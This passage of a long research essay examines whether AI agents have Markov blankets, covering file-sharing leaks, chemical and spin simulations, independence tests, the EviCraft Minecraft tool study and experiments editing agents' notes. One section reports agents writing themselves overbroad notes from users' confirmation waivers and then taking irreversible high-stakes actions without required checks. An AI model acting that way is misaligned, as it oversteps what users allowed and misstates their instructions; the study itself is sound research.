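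infiltration = H(file′ | V, A, P) − H(file′ | V, A, P, E) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Here file′ is the file's next value, and V, A and P are Critch's inside, active boundary and passive boundary. Information can also leak out of the agent. If the agent stores the result of its private coin toss in the file and the colleague copies it directly, exfiltration is also one bit.

Moving the file into the blanket seems a natural solution, since both sides meet there. Suppose that the file stores a setting that is initially off. The agent tosses a coin, X, and flips the setting if it lands heads. The colleague does the same with another coin, Y. The final setting is the exclusive-or of the two, so it is on if exactly one of them flipped it:

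file = X ⊕ Y.

This works like the earlier record of whether two coins matched. Anyone who knows the setting and Y can work out X, so

I(X; Y | file) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

In this extreme case, knowing the file makes the two sides completely dependent. If each side instead writes its own bit to the file and chance decides whose write comes last, the two bits share only about 0.12 bits of information given the file, but the file is still not a blanket.

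Recording the agent's write separately solves the problem, even if the record doesn't reveal everything inside the agent. Suppose the agent has a plan, Z, that matches its write, X, 90% of the time. Given only the file, the plan and the colleague's bit, Y, share about 0.53 bits of information. If the blanket also includes X, the uncertainty about the plan is 0.469 bits whether or not Y is known. The plan and the colleague's bit are then independent given the blanket, although the blanket doesn't reveal whether the plan matches the write.

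The record has to be complete. Suppose a log captures each of the agent's writes with probability one half, regardless of what the write contains, and otherwise leaves a blank. Given the file and the log, the two coins still share half a bit of information on average. Anthropic says Claude Code's snapshots cover edits made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands and usually not those made by sub-agents. They also normally miss edits people make outside Claude Code. A researcher who used the snapshots as a record of the agent's writes would therefore have only a partial log.

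The remaining choice is to put the file outside. Every read is then a sensory state and every write an active state, and the file may change in any way between them. If the log is complete, and the two sides have independent starting states and noise, the factorisation proof guarantees separation.

But the agent's memory is now part of its environment. Suppose an agent stops work on Monday and a new session continues it on Tuesday using the file. With fixed weights, nothing inside the boundary has lasted overnight. Statistically, Tuesday's session is no different from another agent that has found someone else's notes. The blanket therefore doesn't settle whether the two sessions are one agent or two. Xie observes that in ordinary agent systems, whoever deploys the same model and prompt twice decides whether the result is one agent or two.

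### Putting everything shared into the blanket

One can always avoid leaks by making the blanket larger. For example, if an agent and several colleagues can all change a repository of 10,000 files, the blanket can include every file, together with a separate record of each side's reads and writes. The path condition then holds if there are no other connections and the starting states and noise are independent.

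This blanket does not help identify the agent. It contains the project, the agent's notes and the history of who changed what. If it also includes the conversation and the tool results, the only internal states left are the activations and some text the model has not yet sent. These have a boundary, but so do a calculator's circuits, so having a boundary is not enough to make something an agent.

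## Simulations and algorithms that look for Markov blankets in data

The leaks calculated so far come from assumed probabilities. Measuring a real leak requires recording the inside, the outside and the blanket together, which is easiest in a simulation, where every variable is available. Two studies have done this for systems whose parts interact only through a boundary, and in both the boundary failed the snapshot condition.

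### Chemical spots that grow and divide

John Pearson's October 2026 study, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, uses a chemical simulation known as the Gray–Scott model. Two substances spread across a flat square. The substrate, u, flows in everywhere, and the activator, v, decays. Where they meet, one unit of substrate and two of activator become three of activator:

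change in u = diffusion of u − uv² + F(1 − u)

change in v = diffusion of v + uv² − (F + k)v

When the feed rate F is 0.018 and k, the extra rate at which the activator decays, is 0.055, the activator gathers into round spots that grow, stretch and split in two. The spots compete for substrate, and some die. Influence travels only by diffusion, so this is the short-range setting in which Friston expected blankets to be almost inevitable.

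Pearson takes the average of v in a spot's core as the inside and the average of v in a ring around the spot as the outside. His candidate blanket is the flux, the net amount of each substance that diffuses across the spot's edge. He tests three conditions from Friston's work:

- **The blanket changes slowly.** A spot typically moves only about 3% of its radius in the time the background takes to settle. But the flux changes about as fast as the outside does, so Pearson leaves the strict version of this condition undecided.
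- **Exchange has a direction.** Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in all of about 96,000 observations. This is weak evidence, because a spot is by definition a region with a lot of activator and little substrate.
- **The inside and outside are independent given the blanket.** This is the snapshot condition, and it fails.

The inside and outside share about 0.11 bits of information (converted from Pearson's units) when nothing else is known, and about 0.19 bits given the flux, so conditioning on the supposed blanket makes them more dependent. In a linear test, however, the flux removed about 38% of the variance they share, so anyone who had measured only linear correlations would have mistaken the flux for a partial blanket.

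The flux has this effect because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If the inside concentration minus the outside one is 2, an inside value of 7 means an outside value of 5. Knowing the difference creates a dependence between the two sides, as knowing the shared file did when an agent and a colleague could both change it. Pearson also tried the concentrations at the edge, which reduced the dependence by about a fifth, to 0.09 bits.

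A thick band around the spot did work. A spot's radius is about 21 pixels. Pearson measured the dependence between a spot's core and whatever lay beyond the band, then did the same for disks of equal size where there was no spot.

| Width of band (pixels) | Dependence for spots (bits) | Dependence for empty disks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flux only) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | about 0 |
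| 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

The empty disks need a thinner band than the spots do, so the band's success says little about spots in particular.

In another of Pearson's analyses, conditioning on the substrate in several rings around the spot also reduced the dependence almost to zero, but those rings overlapped the region he was using as the outside. He had conditioned on a near copy of the outside, so little dependence could remain. A test on an agent would go wrong in the same way if the log used as its blanket included a full copy of the repository.

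The negative result is more conclusive than the positive one. Averaging cannot create information, so if the averages are dependent given the flux, the full states must be too. If the averages are independent given the flux, as with the thick band, the full states could still be dependent. Both results concern single moments, so neither tests the path condition.

### Small systems far from equilibrium

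*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) tests two systems with only six variables each. The first consists of two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations whose solutions never settle down or repeat. One variable from each set links it to the other, and these two variables form the candidate blanket. The remaining two variables of one set are the inside, and those of the other set are the outside.

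Friston and colleagues had earlier found a blanket in this system, but only after replacing its long-run distribution with a Gaussian, which can represent only linear dependence. They did not claim that the original system had one. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories and counted how often each combination of values occurred, using 25 intervals per variable. They found that the inside and outside remained dependent given the blanket. The grid has about 244 million cells, or 24 per trajectory, so sampling noise alone could look like dependence. To check this, they repeated the calculation with the link removed, and the measured dependence was close to zero.

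Their second system is a network of six spins, each either +1 or −1. At every step one spin updates, with probabilities that depend on the spins that influence it. The network is small enough for them to calculate the conditional mutual information exactly. It was zero when the two spins in every connected pair influenced each other equally. When the influences were unequal, it was generally positive and rose with entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a recording of the system from the same recording played backwards.

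In the earlier example, x and y both copy a coin b. If only one of the three, chosen at random, updates at each step, then in the long run x and y share about 0.07 bits of information given b.

Conor Heins, who co-wrote this study, had earlier argued that sparse coupling makes blankets likely in large systems. The study does not refute that argument, since six variables are very few, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest repeating the tests in larger systems. The guarantee for systems with equal two-way influence is unlikely to help with AI agents, because a coding session played backwards, with test results arriving before the code, would be easy to distinguish from a real one.

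### An algorithm that finds its own boundary

In both studies, the researchers chose the boundary and then tested it. The algorithm by Beck and Ramstead instead chooses a boundary from data on how a system's parts behave. There are about 3.5 billion ways to sort just twenty parts into internal, blanket and external, and many more if the sorting can change over time. To avoid trying them all, the algorithm fits a simplified model:

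- A few summary variables describe the inside, a few describe the blanket and a few describe the outside. They change by linear rules with added noise.
- Each part has a label at each moment: internal, blanket or external. Its observed behaviour depends only on the summary variables that go with its label.
- Labels can change, but a part cannot switch directly between internal and external. It has to belong to the blanket in between.

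To fit the model, the algorithm uses the current summary variables to estimate how probable each label is for each part. It then uses those labels to re-estimate the summary variables, adjusts the model's parameters, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds from at least ten starting points and kept the result with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

Because the labels can move, an object does not have to keep the same parts. The algorithm found a blanket for a flame travelling along a simulated fuse, although Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame has none. It labelled the burning section as internal, the front and back of that section as the blanket, and the rest of the fuse as external. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but these scored lower.

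The other results are harder to interpret. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball swinging into one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. For this system, the most common solution treated the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. The blanket consisted of the balls in the middle of a collision, so it was empty most of the time. Another common solution made the stationary balls the blanket, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.

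In a single Lorenz system, the algorithm labelled the same moving point "object" in one region of its path and "environment" in another. In a simulated cell, it found five objects, but two were the membrane at different stages and two were the nucleus at different stages. These labels may usefully describe how a system changes, but they don't always match what we would ordinarily call a thing and its surroundings.

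### Why finding a blanket this way is not a test

The model's rules contain zeros wherever the inside would directly influence the outside, or the reverse. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, writes these rules as a matrix, which shows that the zeros are fixed in advance and only the other entries can vary. The algorithm will therefore fit a blanket-shaped model to any data, even data from a system without a blanket. Its score only compares such models with one another. A test of whether the system has a blanket would also have to fit a model without the zeros and see which of the two predicts new data better.

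Possati adapts the algorithm to product design by adding requirements that the finished object must meet. If the data provide no information, the requirements alone determine the type of boundary. This is reasonable for designing a cup, but it shows how much the result can depend on the requirements the user chooses.

Even the fitted model may not have a blanket, because its zeros allow the blanket to respond to both sides at once, which can violate the path condition. Beck and Ramstead also warn against using this version for prediction, because its linear rules treat any non-linear behaviour as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new observations.

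### Hidden causes and feedback loops

Under Pearl's rule, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The rule assumes that the graph has no loops and that every variable is observed. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) works out what happens when these assumptions fail.

Suppose that Y copies one hidden coin and X₂ copies another, while X₁ records whether the two coins match. If we could see Y's coin, it would by itself be a blanket for Y. Since we can't, we need both X₁ and X₂. Either one alone gives no information about Y, but together they determine it. Xiang uses the term "district" for variables linked by a chain of hidden common causes like these. Y's blanket consists of the rest of its district, its children and their districts, and the parents of Y and of all these variables. For an agent, the hidden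 cause might be a conversation between two colleagues who then edit different files.

Feedback loops enlarge the blanket in a similar way, because every other variable in a loop with Y joins Y's blanket. An agent, a repository and a colleague who all respond to one another form such a loop, so a graph with one variable for each would put any two of them in the blanket of the third. Using a separate variable for each of them at each moment removes the loop but adds many more variables to the graph.

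Xiang shows that combining the two rules requires further conditions when a system has both hidden causes and loops. He also distinguishes the Markov blanket from a "stable blanket", a set of variables whose relationship to the target stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. In his first example, the Markov blanket has six variables and the stable blanket has four. So a Markov blanket estimated from an agent's logs under one configuration may give wrong predictions under another.

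### Limits on any test of conditional independence

Recording all the right variables is still not enough if they are continuous, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the two sides are conditionally independent, whatever continuous distribution the data come from. When the two sides are conditionally dependent, that test will detect the dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases.

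He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example that explains why. Let C be a random number, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. A and B are then independent given C. But anyone who doesn't look at the thirtieth digit will see that A and B are strongly related and that C seems irrelevant. For any given test and any real dependence, there is an independence disguised this way that the test can't distinguish from the real dependence.

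A useful test therefore needs extra assumptions. A common one is that small changes in the blanket change each side only slightly. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies a method that relies on this assumption. The method groups observations with similar blanket values, shuffles one side's values within each group, and checks whether the real data show more dependence than the shuffled data. Pearson used a version of it for the chemical spots. It is less suitable for text, where adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what an agent does.

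Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply when the blanket can take only a few values, because one can then test each value separately. Tokens are discrete, so this exception covers an agent's logs in principle, but the blanket has too many possible values for this to work in practice. Two runs are comparable only if their blanket values match, and with N equally likely values it takes roughly √N runs before any two match.

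*Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) gives a formula for discrete variables that also grows with the square root of the number of values. Suppose the inside and outside are one bit each, a token can take 100,000 values, and the dependence to detect is 0.1 on the formula's scale. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a blanket of one token requires about 63,000 independent runs, two tokens require 20 million, and five require more than 600 trillion. Real text is more predictable than this assumes, but an agent's context window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

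Small samples are especially misleading here. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) notes that tests become worse at detecting dependence as the number of conditioning variables grows. A test that misses a dependence gives the same result as it would for a true blanket, so adding variables to a proposed blanket can make it appear to work even if it doesn't.

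Errors in the other direction are common too. In two experiments by He and colleagues, a popular test raised false alarms in 21% and 10% of cases, although such tests usually aim for 5%. They trace the problem to errors in estimating how each side depends on the blanket. A valid test is possible if one of these relationships is known exactly.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because someone with the weights and the complete context can calculate the probability of every possible next token given that context, and the test needs this kind of conditional probability. But this helps most with the boundary around a single computation, where independence already follows from the design. For a whole session, one would have to estimate the probabilities by rerunning the agent many times from the same saved state.

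### What a test on an agent's logs would require

No published study appears to have used an AI agent's logs to test for a Markov blanket between the agent and its environment. The closest is *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which is about models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It uses the idea of a Markov blanket to find the smallest set of image regions needed to recover an expert's action. This blanket separates the action from the rest of the image rather than the robot from its environment.

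Ordinary logs would not be enough for such a study, because they mainly record what reached the agent. Detecting a bypass also requires an independent record of the environment, such as every edit that colleagues made to the repository and when they made it. The environment also has to vary, because if nobody edits a file, the study cannot show whether edits to it would reach the agent.

The samples also have to be independent, and steps from a single session aren't, because each step depends on the ones before it. Pearson had the same problem with spots from a single simulation and dealt with it partly by running a thousand simulations from slightly different starting points. A researcher could similarly restart an agent many times from the same workspace.

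Even a large set of logs covers only the actions the agent took. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* describes a case in which a finite model can predict everything one agent and its environment do together, but no finite model can predict how the environment would respond to arbitrary actions. Independence found in one agent's logs may therefore not hold for an agent that behaves differently.

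A much smaller test is feasible now. In the three-coin example from the first section, the shortcut leaked about 0.02 bits. By a standard approximation, about 320 independent runs would give an 80% chance of detecting this leak with a 5% false-alarm rate. That number is manageable because the inside, the outside and the blanket are one bit each. To test a real agent with a similarly small number of runs, a researcher could hold almost everything in the workspace fixed, vary one bit outside the proposed boundary, and record one yes-or-no fact about what the agent does next.

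## Controlled experiments on tools that read the world and worlds that store memory

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed facts outside the language model of agents that play Minecraft, compared what the agents did, and found that their tools were using facts the model had never received. Other researchers have shown how much an agent relies on things outside its model by changing what its surroundings or notes record about its past.

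### Three ways for facts to enter

A Minecraft world is made of blocks, and many of the most useful ones, such as diamond ore, are buried out of sight. Human players have to dig to find them. Language-model agents usually play through ready-made tools, including one that collects a given type of block. Standard versions of this tool search the game's data on the currently loaded part of the world, pick a matching block and move the agent to it. They don't check whether the agent could have seen the block, so an agent can reach buried ore with a single call.

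Yi and colleagues distinguish three places where facts about the world can enter an agent system:

- Pushed observations are what the harness puts into the model's input automatically, such as a list of nearby blocks.
- Queries are the model's own requests for information, such as whether there is diamond ore nearby.
- Reads inside tools happen while a tool carries out an action, for example when it chooses a target or plans a route.

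They examined the released code of five earlier systems with tools of this kind. Three restricted pushed observations to what the agent could perceive, but none restricted what the tools read.

### Evidence closure

To control all three, Yi and colleagues put a program between the agent and the game. The program keeps a record of known facts, and every query and tool has to work from that record. Yi and colleagues compare two rules for what goes into the record.

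Under the grounded rule, a fact enters the record only if it is in the agent's line of sight or the agent discovers it by contact, for instance by breaking a block. This is more generous than real eyesight, because the agent sees up to 64 blocks in all directions, even in the dark, and never mistakes one type of block for another. However, the record drops any block that the agent hasn't seen for 20 seconds. Under the loaded rule, the record contains every block and creature in the loaded region around the agent, including buried ones. This matches what standard tools read.

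The agent's evidence consists of the history of this record, the agent's own state (such as its position, health and inventory) and any screenshots it has requested. A system is evidence-closed if all its decisions depend on the world only through this evidence. The decisions include which observations to show the model, how to answer a query and which target a tool chooses. In a closed system,

decision = f(evidence so far, starting state of the agent, random seeds).

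Standard tools look up the ore's location themselves, so the state of the world is one of the system's inputs. A closed system lacks that input, so it must behave the same way, apart from chance, in any two worlds that have given it the same evidence. Computer security researchers call this kind of requirement non-interference.

### Pairs of worlds

In ordinary play the record mostly matches the world, so a violation would be hard to notice. Yi and colleagues therefore built pairs of worlds in which the record does not match the world, and ran the same fixed script in both worlds of each pair, without a language model.

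In one pair of worlds, the agent stands in a closed stone room, and a diamond ore lies outside in a different place in each world. Under the grounded rule, a search for diamond ore finds nothing and the collection tool mines nothing in either world. Under the loaded rule, the tool mines the ore in both. In a control, the script first takes the agent to see the ore, and the tool can then mine it under the grounded rule too.

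Another pair of worlds tests false beliefs. The agent sees a sheep, and then a wall hides it. The sheep stays where it was in one world and moves six blocks away in the other. Under the grounded rule, the agent heads for the old position in both worlds and fails to find the sheep that moved. Under the loaded rule, it finds the sheep in both. A closed system therefore has to make some mistakes, because an agent that never went to the wrong place would have to be getting information from somewhere other than its evidence.

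All seven cases of this test came out as Yi and colleagues had predicted. The cases cover only particular calls, but a proof extends the result to whole agents. It shows that any program that reaches the world only through closed calls is itself closed, provided that its starting state and random seeds are independent of the world. The proof of the path condition needed a similar assumption about starting states. The agent runs as a separate program and connects to the game only through its calls.

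### How closure differs from a blanket

Closure resembles the path condition, with the history of the evidence as the blanket. Once that history is fixed, hidden facts don't affect what the agent decides. But closure is stricter because it must hold for every pair of worlds, however improbable, as must Lewandowski and colleagues' boundary.

Closure also restricts influence in only one direction. It has no counterpart to exfiltration, so the agent may change the world in ways that nobody records. The world can also act on the agent's body without warning. If the agent digs into hidden lava, the lava becomes part of its evidence only once the agent burns.

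A system can be closed even when its evidence is not a blanket. Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, the agent tosses a private coin to decide which one to open, and the evidence records only whether it found the diamond. The decision depends only on the coin, so the system is closed. But anyone who knows that the agent succeeded and where the diamond was can work out how the coin landed. Given the evidence, the coin and the diamond's location share one bit of information. Recording the agent's choice removes this dependence, as recording the agent's write did for the shared file. In EviCraft, the agent's position would usually reveal such a choice.

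Closure depends on what counts as evidence. An agent with standard tools is closed under the loaded rule because that rule treats every loaded block as known. We can always achieve closure by counting more facts as evidence, just as we can always repair a blanket by making it larger. The grounded rule is more informative because it reflects whether the agent found the diamond by searching for it, which is what we care about.

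### A blanket around the model but not around its tools

The tokens in the context window are still a blanket for the model's activations, whichever rule the tools follow. They can fail to be a blanket when the boundary also encloses the tools.

Suppose that an ore is equally likely to be at either of two hidden sites, and the model calls the collection tool. The messages up to that moment are the same in both cases, so they contain nothing about the site. Under the loaded rule, the tool heads for the right one anyway:

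I(tool's target; ore's site | messages so far) = 1 bit.

Given the same messages, the model's activations and the site share zero bits of information. This remains true if the tool later reports the ore's coordinates, because the report becomes one of the messages. A researcher who examined only the message log could correctly conclude that it separates the model from the world, but would be wrong to conclude that it separates the combined system of model and tools from the world.

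Counting the tools as part of the environment would avoid the leak, because a tool's report would then be an ordinary sensory state. But then the search that found the diamond took place in the environment, and the agent only requested it. It would be inconsistent to place the tools outside the agent when testing for a blanket and then credit the agent with their search. Coding agents raise the same issue, since a tool that renames a function throughout a codebase may read hundreds of files that never enter the context window.

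### How much the hidden reads mattered

Yi and colleagues ran six language models in the same harness, with the same prompts and tools. Each model played each of ten worlds five times under each rule, for a total of 600 runs on the main task. In this task, the agent has one hour of game time to reach as many of 22 milestones as it can, each worth between 10 and 300 points. The milestones start with collecting wood and end with opening a portal to another dimension.

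Three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) reached the diamond in 32–40% of runs under the grounded rule and in 76–94% under the loaded rule. Their scores were 32 to 40 points higher under the loaded rule. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led them by 15 to 18 points under the grounded rule, so what the tools could read mattered more than the choice among these models.

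Yi and colleagues also tested two of the models in a mixed setting, where pushed observations and the model's queries stayed grounded and only the tools could access loaded data.

| Model | What is loaded | Score | Runs reaching diamond | Runs reaching obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Nothing | 139.6 | 32% | 2% |
| | Tools only | 165.6 | 80% | 28% |
| | Everything | 176.8 | 90% | 50% |
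| GLM 5.3 Flash | Nothing | 136.4 | 32% | 0% |
| | Tools only | 168.0 | 88% | 26% |
| | Everything | 168.6 | 76% | 38% |

For DeepSeek, the tools alone recovered 26.0 points of the 37.2-point gap between the two rules, or 70% (95% interval 48% to 92%). For GLM, they recovered 98% (81% to 121%). These shares are imprecise because there were only ten worlds. Even so, restricting only what the model receives and requests left most of the leak open.

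Much of it came from one tool, which digs a tunnel until it reaches a given type of block. The tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks in 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to it. When Yi and colleagues grounded that one lookup, the share recovered fell from 70% to 48%.

The two rules also differ in how far the agent can see and how long the record lasts, but these differences explain little of the gap. Removing only the line-of-sight requirement from the grounded rule closed 93% of the gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM. Yi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek on separate parts of the game. On tasks where nothing was hidden, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the grounded rule and 149 under the loaded rule. On tasks that required finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts under the grounded rule and 125 under the loaded rule.

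Players can find the diamond without the hidden information. Thirty human volunteers using the same tools under the grounded rule made a diamond pickaxe in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek.

The weakest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained 10 points from the loaded rule, and the 95% interval includes zero. Its tools had the same access as the other models' tools, but it rarely got far enough in the game to benefit. A small difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that a boundary is closed. The paired worlds are a better test because they show whether a hidden fact can change a tool's choice, even if the agent gains nothing from it.

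Minecraft is convenient for this experiment because each world contains one agent and game time stops while the model computes, so nothing changes between actions. Yi and colleagues also controlled the only connection between the agent and the game. On a live network, by contrast, other people and programs keep acting, and no single program controls every read.

### A path on the ground

In EviCraft, the agent system received information about the world by a route that wasn't visible in the messages. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where all the information reaches the agent through its senses, but the environment stores some of what the agent would otherwise have to learn or remember.

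They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one. In their example, Alice marks her place in a book by folding the corner of the page. When she later sees the folded corner, she can be certain she once saw the page unfolded. More generally, o is an artifact of another observation o′ if the agent only ever observes o after observing o′.

Their theorem states that an artifact makes part of the agent's history redundant. Let H be a history that contains an artifact, and let H′ be the same history without the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. Then H′ is just as useful for predicting the next observation, O:

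I(O; H) = I(O; H′).

The proof splits the information in H into two parts:

I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; deleted observation | H′).

The last term is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which already reveals the deleted observation.

The theorem holds if the artifact also shows when the earlier observation happened, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose a folded corner on Wednesday proves only that Alice saw the page unfolded on Monday or Tuesday. If we delete Monday's observation and the remaining history shows an unfolded page on Tuesday, we can't tell what she saw on Monday, so the deletion may lose information.

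Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory if, without the artifacts, an agent of the same design would need more capacity to do equally well. They measure an agent's capacity by its number of learnable weights.

Their experiments use a 13-by-13 grid. A simple learning program starts in one cell, receives a reward each time it finds a goal, and then returns to the start. It sees a small image of the cells around it, and each cell has its own faint pattern of random dots. A visible line marks the shortest path to the goal in one condition but not in another. The simplest program has between 16 and 576 weights for each possible move, and versions with fewer weights also see a smaller image. Martin and colleagues ran every condition 30 times and report the average total reward.

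| Weights per move | No path | Shortest path visible | Learner's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

A learner with 16 weights and a visible path collected more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path. By Martin and colleagues' measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per move.

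But the researchers drew this path, not the learner, and it leads straight to the goal, so it is more like a signpost than a memory. The fading trail is a better test because the learner leaves it behind as it moves, but its effect is much smaller. It raised the reward of a learner with 256 weights by 11%. Martin and colleagues count this as externalised memory because that learner also beat one with 400 weights and no trail. However, the 400-weight learner did slightly worse than the 256-weight one even when neither had a trail, so the comparison overstates the trail's benefit.

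The trail may also have helped for a reason unrelated to memory, by making it easier to tell one place from another. In a further condition, Martin and colleagues scattered fixed shapes across the grid as landmarks, which record nothing about where the learner has been. With these landmarks, the learner with 256 weights collected 7,657, about the same as with its own trail.

"Memory" also has an unusual meaning here. The learner chooses each move from the current image alone, and its weights store what it has learned about good moves, not a record of events. Small neural networks were also tested, and they benefited from some of the fixed paths but couldn't learn a good policy with the fading trail. So the experiment shows that marks in the environment can reduce how much a small learner has to learn, but it doesn't show that a language agent's files are its memory.

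The blanket around the learner is still intact, because the learner gets information about the path only through its images and rewards and affects the world only through its moves. If its initial weights and random choices are independent of the grid, the path condition holds with the trail on the outside. Yet the same learner with 16 weights collects 184 or 6,467 depending on what is drawn on the ground. So even when the blanket is intact, what it encloses may not be enough to explain the agent's success. This is a problem for the view that the whole agent lies inside the blanket, and it gives some support to the extended-mind argument about notebooks. Martin and colleagues conclude that memory can cut across the conventional boundary between agent and environment.

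### Changing an agent's notes

Other experimenters have changed a language agent's own notes. The cleanest such experiment in 2026 seems to be the one by Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, to keep notes in ordinary files during long tasks. The tasks were shopping, repairing software, answering research questions and building machine-learning models. When the agent's record became too long, the harness cleared it, and the agent had to continue from what it had saved.

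At the first clearing, Luo and colleagues made three copies of the entire state. They left the notes unchanged in the first, emptied the note files without deleting them in the second, and replaced the notes in the third with notes of similar length from a different task of the same kind. The model, task state, all other files, random settings and remaining budget were identical, so only the contents of the notes could explain a systematic difference between the copies.

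Emptying the notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them reduced it by 11.5. Both changes lowered success on all four kinds of task. The largest loss from empty notes was 29.4 points in shopping, where later purchases depend on earlier ones. These figures measure reliance on the notes but not on all stored information, because an agent repairing a program, for example, could still find its half-finished repair among the other files.

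The loss is 14.1 points whether we count the notes as internal or external, so we can't use it to choose a boundary. The study is also limited to one small model and to notes that last for a single task.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, made more selective changes over a longer period. They let 13 agents, each running Claude Code, spend 30 hours on a simulated island without an assigned task. Every hour the harness started a new session and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over. Afterwards the researchers picked three of the agents, deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each one's notes, and gave it four timed tasks, with five runs of each:

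- One agent had noted that a hard throw of a rock creates new blocks. Without this, the number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two on average, which is as many as the island's original 12 blocks allow. Its other scores didn't change.
- Another had wrongly noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this belief made its tallest tower taller.
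- The third had noted that a block goes higher if thrown during a jump. Without this, the time it needed to land a block on the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, though it also got more objects up there, apparently by slower and more reliable means.

The exact numbers are rough because each task had only five runs, but deleting a few lines of text removed one ability and left others intact, without changing the model's weights. Cloos and colleagues use "agent" for the complete deployed system, so by their definition they altered the agent itself.

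An agent's notes to itself can greatly change how it acts later. In an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent during minor coding chores that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment. The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible actions without the necessary check rose from less than 1% without a note to 66–81% with one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose to 35–58%. Nobody had tampered with the notes, but the agents tended to overstate what the user had said. Of 599 notes rated, 93% were broader than the original instruction.

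To compare this with the leaks calculated earlier, suppose a coin toss decided whether to load the note, and the rate of unsafe actions was 81% with it and 1% without. The toss and a single action would then share about 0.6 bits of information. With seven runs with the note and seven without, we would detect the difference about 85% of the time. Detecting the shortcut in the three-coin example would take about 320 runs.

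Stored text does not always have this much influence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience of agents in four systems, using 13 models. The agents depended heavily on detailed records of earlier attempts but often ignored short summaries of the lessons. In one system that stored only summaries, removing them reduced success, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. Comparing an agent only with and without a file can exaggerate how much the contents matter. Luo and colleagues' third copy, which had the wrong notes, helps avoid this problem. The agent in Luo and colleagues' experiment may have depended more on its notes because they concerned its current task and because training had taught it to use them.

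A stored fact also has no effect until the harness loads it. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most of the memory systems tested could repeat a stored fact when asked for it directly. But when the fact mattered and the question didn't mention it, it reached the model's context in only 0.8–12% of runs. One system could recall a user's tree-nut allergy on request, but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds. Editing the stored allergy would probably not have changed the recommendation, so an experimenter has to record what the harness loaded as well as what the store contained.

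The effect may also take time to appear. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a robot controller's stored history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, while keeping its current input the same. After early replacements, the robot's immediate movements didn't show which target it would choose, but in all 24 continuations under each condition it eventually went for the target in the stored history, so a test that recorded only its next movement would have missed the effect.

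## Observations of deployed agents: writable records and shared servers

The agents in EviCraft could be closed because a single program controlled their only connection to the game. Most deployed agents have no such program. They keep their records in ordinary files on someone's computer and send their requests to a model on a server that many other people use. Researchers have examined both the files and the servers, and found influences that don't pass through any message or tool result.

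### Records and notes in ordinary files

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, since both manage files, running programs and network connections. They took 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks, such as memory limits and file locks, and looked for a counterpart for each in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way. They found no counterpart for 65, most of which were protections. Another 26 had counterparts, but the protection these provided depended on the model following instructions or on a check that did not cover every route.

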